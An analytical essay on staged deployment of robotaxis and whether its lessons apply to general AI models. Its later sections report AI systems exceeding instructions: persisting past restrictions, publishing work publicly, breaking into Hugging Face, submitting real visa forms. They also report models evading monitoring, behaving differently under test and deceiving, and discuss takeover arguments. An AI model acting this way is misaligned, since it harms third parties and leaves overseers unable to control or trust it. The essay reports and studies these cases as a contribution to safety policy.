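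Other road users have not agreed to take part in staged deployment, either. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes the objection that a drug company could not excuse a death in a cancer trial by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway. Drug trials expose people to unproven treatments, but in stages, with their consent, and under regulators who can stop the trial. The comparison therefore supports outside supervision more than it supports waiting until the cars are perfect.

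RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that public anger over a crash by a car released too early could halt the whole industry, losing any lives it would have saved.

RAND's comparison also doesn't settle what to do about a known fault. For example, keeping robotaxis away from stopped school buses for a month would delay very little of the benefit that Kalra and Groves calculated.

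### The chance of seeing a fault

Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of encounters with some situation, such as a school bus that has stopped for children. The chance that a car gets through one encounter without failing is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n separate encounters without failing is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

A first release of 20 cars, run for two school weeks, would probably not reveal a fault that appears once in 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses. If each car meets one stopped bus per school day, the 20 cars have 200 encounters, and the chance of seeing the fault is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent. A fleet of 3,000 cars has 3,000 encounters in a single day. The chance of at least one failure that day is 95 per cent, and the fleet would average about three failures every school day until someone fixed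 the fault.

| How often the fault appears | 20 cars, two school weeks (200 encounters) | 3,000 cars, one day (3,000 encounters) | 3,000 cars, one school week (15,000 encounters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 26% | 78% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 14% |

A small release can reveal common faults but often misses rare ones. Having fewer encounters limits the harm, but it also limits what the company can learn. The 20 cars would need 150 school days, most of a school year, to have as many encounters as the full fleet has in one day. A company that expands after a trial that reveals no faults may therefore discover the rarer ones only when thousands of cars have them.

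The formula also holds only if somebody notices every failure. If people notice only one in ten, a fault that appears once in 1,000 encounters is as hard to find as one that appears once in 10,000 and is always noticed, and the chance of finding it in a day with the full fleet drops from 95 to 26 per cent. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles, but the agency's file listed only the Atlanta incident.

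Even a complete count of failures can mislead if it doesn't separate them by type. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can err by intervening unnecessarily or by failing to intervene when there is danger. They found that an assessor whose records don't distinguish these errors can reach "dangerously optimistic" conclusions, even when trying to use the records cautiously.

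A safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary. To sort the errors, engineers have to reconstruct, usually in simulation, what would have happened without braking.

### What clean miles can show

The same formula gives the number of clean encounters, meaning ones without a failure, that a company needs before it can claim that a fault is rare. If the true failure rate were p, a run of n clean encounters would have probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out a value of p with 95 per cent confidence once that probability falls to 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

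n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The top of the fraction is about −3.0, and for small p the bottom is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n encounters without a failure, a company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet must therefore drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human average. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

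Waymo was driving two million miles a week in 2025, according to NHTSA, and at that rate would take about two years and eight months to cover 275 million miles. It has since passed four million miles a week, which cuts the time to about 16 months. Kalra and Paddock calculated 12.5 years for a test fleet of 100 cars. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, estimated perhaps 20 years when Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week. Growth has made this test practical, but only for the weakest claim, that the cars are no worse than average. Showing a 20 per cent improvement in the death rate would still take more than 50 years at the current pace.

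These figures assume that the failure rate stays the same while the miles accumulate, but a software release can change it. If a company drives two million miles a week and replaces its software every month, each version drives about 8.7 million miles. By the rule of three, a month without a death shows only that the version's death rate is below about 34 per 100 million miles, which is some 30 times the human rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that frequent updates may make the amount of testing needed "prohibitive, or simply infeasible".

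Throwing away all the earlier evidence would be too strict, since most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged. Researchers have tried to calculate how much of that evidence a company may keep. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does this with conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the limited prior confidence an assessor can justify and assumes the worst about everything else. It uses what the assessor knows about how the failure rate before a change relates to the rate after it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the method to a car that drives in the same city in a different season, and relies on the assumption that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones.

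Much depends on the assumption that an update is no worse than the version before it. Waymo presumably believed this of its August 2025 release, yet by the company's own account that release caused school bus violations. A company therefore needs an independent reason to think that an update is harmless, such as tests of the functions it might disturb.

### When a company can say that a fix worked

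A repair also changes the software, so the count of clean encounters starts again. If a fault used to appear once in 1,000 encounters, it takes 3,000 clean encounters after the repair to show that the rate has fallen, and 30,000 to show that it has fallen at least tenfold. No number of clean encounters can show that the rate is zero.

Waymo's freeway repair of June 2026 illustrates how long it can take to tell whether a repair worked. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes on three dates in the roughly 26 weeks between the public launch of freeway rides and the pause in May. After they returned to freeways, about 14 weeks passed without a reported entry. If the repair had done nothing and the cars had driven the same distance each week, those 14 weeks would have contained 1.6 such dates on average, and the chance of none would have been e^−1.6, or about 20 per cent. It would have taken about 26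 weeks without an entry for that chance to fall to 5 per cent.

The result depends on how far the cars drove and how the events are counted. If the cars drove twice as many freeway miles per week over the summer, the chance of a clean run falls to about 4 per cent, which would be fairly good evidence that the repair helped. Thirteen cars entered closed lanes on those three dates, but their entries were not independent. Treating them as 13 independent events would lower the chance to about 0.1 per cent, and an engineer who did so would have thought the repair was proven, though cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn.

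The evidence from Austin's school buses is stronger. Their cameras had recorded about 1.5 violations per week before Waymo's fix, and the company then reported about 20 school weeks without a citation. By the rule of three, the citation rate was probably below 0.15 per week, a tenth of the earlier rate. This is consistent with a successful repair, though the pattern took most of a year to appear.

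The rule of three also shows what a company risks by expanding early. After n miles without a failure, the next m miles could still contain as many as 3m/n failures on average. A company that has driven 10 million miles without a failure should therefore be prepared for up to 15 failures in its next 50 million miles.

### Waymo's crash record

Crashes with injuries are much more common than deaths, so their rate can be estimated reliably after fewer miles. Waymo publishes the largest comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

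| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and counts them regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

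That last adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have had 74 per cent fewer injury crashes. The air-bag comparison has no such adjustment and gives the same 82 per cent. Waymo's method is also better than Tesla's, because it compares crashes of the same type in the same locations.

Waymo's researchers published earlier versions of the study, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The second found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer crashes at junctions, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than the newest human-driven cars, so the age of the human-driven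 cars cannot explain the gap.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial bumps in those years, so the researchers read the descriptions of several hundred crashes and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have called the police about. This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

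Two different methods therefore produce similar results, which is good reason to believe that the cars injure people less often than average drivers do on the same kinds of street. But Teoh and colleagues used mileage data that Waymo supplied and crash descriptions that Waymo wrote and partly redacted. They also point out that the injury figures are biased because nearly half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so nobody inside them could be hurt. Waymo replies that air bags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which air bags deployed fell just as much.

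The IIHS study's results varied widely by city. It found that Waymo's cars had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on just two Waymo crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published the mileage needed to tell whether this is because Waymo's cars drive more on slow streets.

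Both studies also leave out some of the circumstances in which the recent problems occurred. The IIHS data end in December 2024, before the release that caused the school bus violations, and neither study covers freeways. Waymo combines the miles driven on all its software versions, arguing that separating them would leave too few for firm conclusions. The totals still allow a rough check. Waymo (2026) had reported the same 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes three months earlier, at 220 million miles, so the next 51 million miles must have been about as safe. The overall injury rate has apparently not got worse with recent software.

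Serious injuries and deaths are harder to judge because there have been so few. Waymo's 95 per cent reduction is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Because chance has a large effect on such a small count, the true average could easily be as low as one or as high as eight, but even eight would be a large reduction. Waymo says it can't yet draw a conclusion about deaths alone. It leaves a crash out of the serious category if it hasn't obtained a police report in time, so the count may be slightly low.

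A report from Hunter College and Open Plans reached the opposite conclusion for New York. It estimated that Waymo's rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that disputes the report, points out that a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case. If the case is based on three crashes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, too wide a range to show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous than those drivers.

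None of this applies to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) likewise says there is no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims.

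### How a low crash rate can hide a repeated violation

A fault that appears only in uncommon situations barely changes an average over hundreds of millions of miles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars illegally passed 1,000 school buses a year and injured a child in one case out of 100, or ten children a year. The fleet drives about 208 million miles a year (four million a week), so ten more injury crashes would raise its rate from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles. The reported reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 per cent to 81. If the cars passed the buses without hitting anyone, as they did in Austin, neither figure would change.

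Waymo answered one of the Austin violations by citing its low rate of injuries to pedestrians. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman rejects that defence, arguing that no court would accept a good record elsewhere as an excuse for passing school buses. He proposes that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, takes nearly the opposite view. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he said these technologies should be judged on data from millions of miles and not on "a single viral video".

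The average injury rate is the better guide to whether Waymo's cars should be on city streets at all, because removing them would expose more people to human drivers, who injure others more often. It is little help in deciding whether the cars should drive near school buses or freeway roadworks before a known fault is fixed. For that decision, the company needs to know how often the cars fail when they encounter one.

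The public evidence is also weakest on per-encounter figures. Koopman's tenfold estimate for school buses compares 24 violations among about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 per cent, with roughly 1 per cent of human drivers. But a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day and probably meets many more school buses than a private car, so a rate per vehicle exaggerates the difference.

Koopman's standard is easiest to apply when a company can avoid the situation, as Waymo can avoid freeways. No operating limit would have kept Cruise's cars away from a pedestrian lying in the road, because that can happen on any street. A company has to search its records and simulations for a fault like that before anyone is hurt, because the fault can exist even when the crash rate is low, and a small trial probably won't reveal it.

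## Whether the lesson carries over to general AI systems

General AI systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers often release these systems first to their own staff, then to selected customers and then to the public, a practice they call iterative deployment. The reasoning is the same as for staged deployment of cars. How well that reasoning carries over depends on how much harm one failure can do, whether outsiders see the failure, and whether the company must report it. It also depends on whether the company can withdraw the system, and whether the system behaves the same when nobody is watching.

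### What the AI companies say

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, relies on iterative deployment more openly than most. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world. If progress came that way, developers would learn little about strong systems from weak ones, and the safest course would be to treat every system with great caution. OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model for this reason. It now holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because it expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each similar enough to the next that people can find faults while the stakes are fairly low.

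Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He also argued that the post tilts OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, so caution and gradual release were compatible even then. His objection about the burden of proof is more important. Waymo's cars kept driving near stopped school buses partly because nobody could prove that they were about to hurt a child.

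OpenAI also accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It says it borrows the idea of layered defences from fields including autonomous vehicles. With layered defences, an accident happens only if every safeguard fails. Uber's test cars also had several safeguards, but in Tempe the software, the factory brakes and the operator all failed to act in time.

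The best evidence for iterative deployment comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which then took unwanted actions that the company's tests had missed. When it met a restriction, it often kept trying to finish the task, whereas earlier models usually gave up. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in limited form after turning the failures into new tests, retraining the model and adding a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour closer to what users had asked for.

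A small release had exposed a fault, and engineers had found part of the cause before more people got the model. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, but not all. OpenAI also reported several weeks of use without a serious case. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash was similarly narrow, and Waymo's June freeway repair seemed to work for about 14 weeks. The model's persistence was also new, which is evidence against the assumption that each system closely resembles the one before.

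Anthropic, which makes Claude, also releases some models to selected partners first. When OpenAI announced a pause in August 2026, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed a case its guardrails had not prevented. A model in testing was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them.

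AI developers combine gradual release with other precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluator METR, finds that developers' policies include commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before safeguards are ready. In September 2026 OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing certain training runs on their most capable models. California already requires a safety case from robotaxi companies, though the case covers the finished system and not its training.

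OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, supports both building smarter AI and limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits would be "evolving", and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). His criticism is fair to the word "evolving", but the safeguard requirement resembles California's phased permits for robotaxis, which work because the company does not judge its own application.

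### What self-driving experts conclude

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA safety adviser, argues in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that automation moves human error from the driver to the people who write the software. She also warns that AI failures are hard to predict and that the systems need continual maintenance as the world changes. All of this applies to language models, so a developer's staffing and safety culture matter as much as its technology, as they did at Uber.

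Koopman argues that a good average safety record does not excuse negligence in a particular situation, and in *Embodied AI Safety* (2025) he extends this argument to other machines under AI control. Developers of general AI are in a weaker position than Waymo because they have no good average to cite. There is no agreed equivalent of a mile driven or an injury crash, and no human rate to compare with when one model does the work of a programmer, a clerk and a tutor.

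The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people adopt a technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and they use self-driving cars as an example. In their view, the years between a working prototype and widespread use give developers and regulators time to find faults. Waymo's long progress from test cars to a commercial fleet fits this account well, but Tesla put driver assistance into millions of cars while investigators were still asking for basic safeguards.

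Slow adoption also protects people only from harms that depend on customers using a product. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models were running with reduced safeguards, had no instruction to target Hugging Face, and compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems too. The break-in did not depend on any customer adopting the models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, likewise warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A robotaxi company can keep an unfinished car on a closed track, but a model that can use a computer may get out of its test environment.

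### Failures that allow no second attempt

Staged deployment depends on people surviving the early failures and being able to correct them. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this would not hold for an AI system far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, because it could stop anyone from correcting it. Developers can safely test weaker systems, but those systems can't prevent correction in the same way, so their good behaviour is poor evidence of how the stronger one would behave. He concludes that developers have to succeed on the "first critical try".

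A trial cannot settle such a case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible disaster each time someone gives it a long task. By the rule of three, ruling out a chance that high with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million tasks without a disaster. But if the chance really is one in a million, a trial of that size has a 95 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Waymo faces the same arithmetic when it measures its death rate, but after a fatal crash engineers can still fix the software and regulators can still ground the fleet.

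OpenAI would reply that progress is gradual, so smaller failures should come first. This argument has some merit, since Cruise's collision software could misjudge where an impact had occurred, and engineers might have caught that in harmless bumps long before a woman was under a car. The unwanted actions of OpenAI's long-running model were a similar warning. The disagreement is over whether every disastrous failure has a harmless version that appears earlier. A car does not hide its faults, but Yudkowsky expects a capable system with the wrong goals to behave well until it no longer has to. The incidents of 2026 show that some warnings arrive early, but they can't show that all will.

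OpenAI lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible harms from AI, and says it may restrict a model to trusted users or release only tools that the model has developed. Most failures of today's systems, such as a wrong answer or a deleted file, do far less damage. For these failures, a small release limits the harm much as a small fleet does.

### Seeing a failure and having to report it

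School bus cameras and passers-by with phones recorded Waymo's cars behaving dangerously because the cars drive on public streets. Chatbot users can also notice false answers, and they often publish them. But an AI agent, which takes actions on its own, leaves most of its traces in computer logs. A visa office that receives an incomplete form, for example, cannot easily tell that an agent sent it.

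Some failures reach outsiders anyway. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a 2026 policy brief from the research institute GovAI, says that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and firms that AI agents had broken into. Developers may also miss failures in their own systems. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It has since made monitoring compulsory for such runs with its stronger models, which takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the runs themselves.

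The duty to report has gaps in both industries. NHTSA's order covers only crashes. California's AI law also has a reporting threshold, and state officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below it, according to GovAI. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules require no independent investigation. GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses, including those during training and internal use. A similar rule for cars would have required Zoox to report its 62 lane crossings as they happened, without waiting for a recall.

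The White House's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then assigned an official to design a way for them to do so. Car companies have had a fixed reporting deadline, with a fine for missing it, since 2021. Without those, it is hard to say when an AI company is late. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, criticizes OpenAI for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. That delay is a failure of disclosure, but calling it concealment would require evidence of the company's reasons.

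### Stopping a model

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can stop it faster than Waymo can bring its cars in. OpenAI can halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Deciding to give the order may take much longer. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work.

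Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has done. In one incident, OpenAI's long-running model published a new training method on a public website, although it had been told to share results only inside the company. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other teams had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries in a public contest cited it. This did no obvious harm, but stolen data or malicious software would spread in the same way. And if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it cannot recall the copies.

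OpenAI paused or cancelled work several times in 2026. Some of these pauses involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

| Reason | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions by the long-running model | Staff access to it | Limited access resumed several weeks before 20 July |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks, under stricter controls |
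| The break-in and early tests of a new model, Astra | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| Possible "critical" hacking ability in Astra, 7 August | Internal work that did not meet stricter security rules | Resumed in stages |
| Poor alignment tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The planned October release | OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions |

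OpenAI's cancelled release compares well with most of the car cases because the company acted on test results before the public had the product. Cruise's executives, by contrast, kept their cars driving after a woman had been seriously hurt. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

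The earlier pauses are closer to Waymo's in May 2026. In each case, the company chose to stop part of its work after a failure, made changes, and decided for itself when they were good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the largest run restarted once new safety and security requirements were in place. Waymo's freeway repair in June also met the company's own standard, but its cars were driving in closed lanes again by October.

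### Behaviour under observation

As far as anyone has reported, robotaxis do not drive better when a regulator is watching. Austin's cameras gave useful evidence because the cars passed school buses whether or not a camera was running. But companies can design software to behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less until it ended.

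Language models may meet this condition less well. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that it carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson reports that the model often appeared to be aware that it was in a simulation. It might therefore behave better in reality, but Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment testing team, still found the results concerning. He said the model's reasoning was uncertain and that it attacked even targets it had described as real. The same danger appeared in Anthropic's visa form case, where a test ended on a live government website.

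The opposite error, in which a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, would matter more for staged deployment. Even many clean results from such a model would be weak evidence of how it will behave in use. The school bus calculation is valid only if the failure rate is the same in trials and in service. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is also better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, which would make failures after release harder to count.

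OpenAI's tests had been much more encouraging. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company built simulated tasks that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Without its usual safeguards, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. AISI published its less favourable findings four weeks later. Both results can be right, because the tests posed different situations. They may also mean that OpenAI's fix worked in the situation it was designed for but less well elsewhere, as with Waymo's school bus fix. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment test before staff may use it, according to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the company's report on the model's safety tests. The requirement is sensible, but its value depends on how closely the model's behaviour in the test matches its behaviour outside it.

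### More users or a more capable model

"Deployment" covers two different changes, and the comparison with cars works much better for the first, in which a company gives the same model to more people or connects it to more tools. This is like adding cars or streets. If the company watches closely and can limit access again, it should find ordinary faults while the harm they cause is still tolerable. OpenAI's plan to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities before other security specialists is a reasonable use of this gradual approach.

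A company can also replace the model with a more capable one. This is closer to a major software release in a robotaxi fleet, except that the new system may be able to do things that no earlier one could. Evidence from the old model is then a weaker guide to the new one, and a mistake may do more harm. The company has to rely more on tests, containment and outside review before release, because waiting for failures in use is least acceptable where a failure might be irreversible.

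Jackson argues that OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but that no private company should make such decisions alone. Rivals stand to gain from any delay, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. The history of robotaxis supports him, since California's regulator barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after the company had relied on another software update. That same month, OpenAI began bringing in METR and three other organizations to examine its models and safeguards on site, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organizations may notice problems that OpenAI's staff miss. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, lets the company's leaders reject even their own safety advisers' recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.
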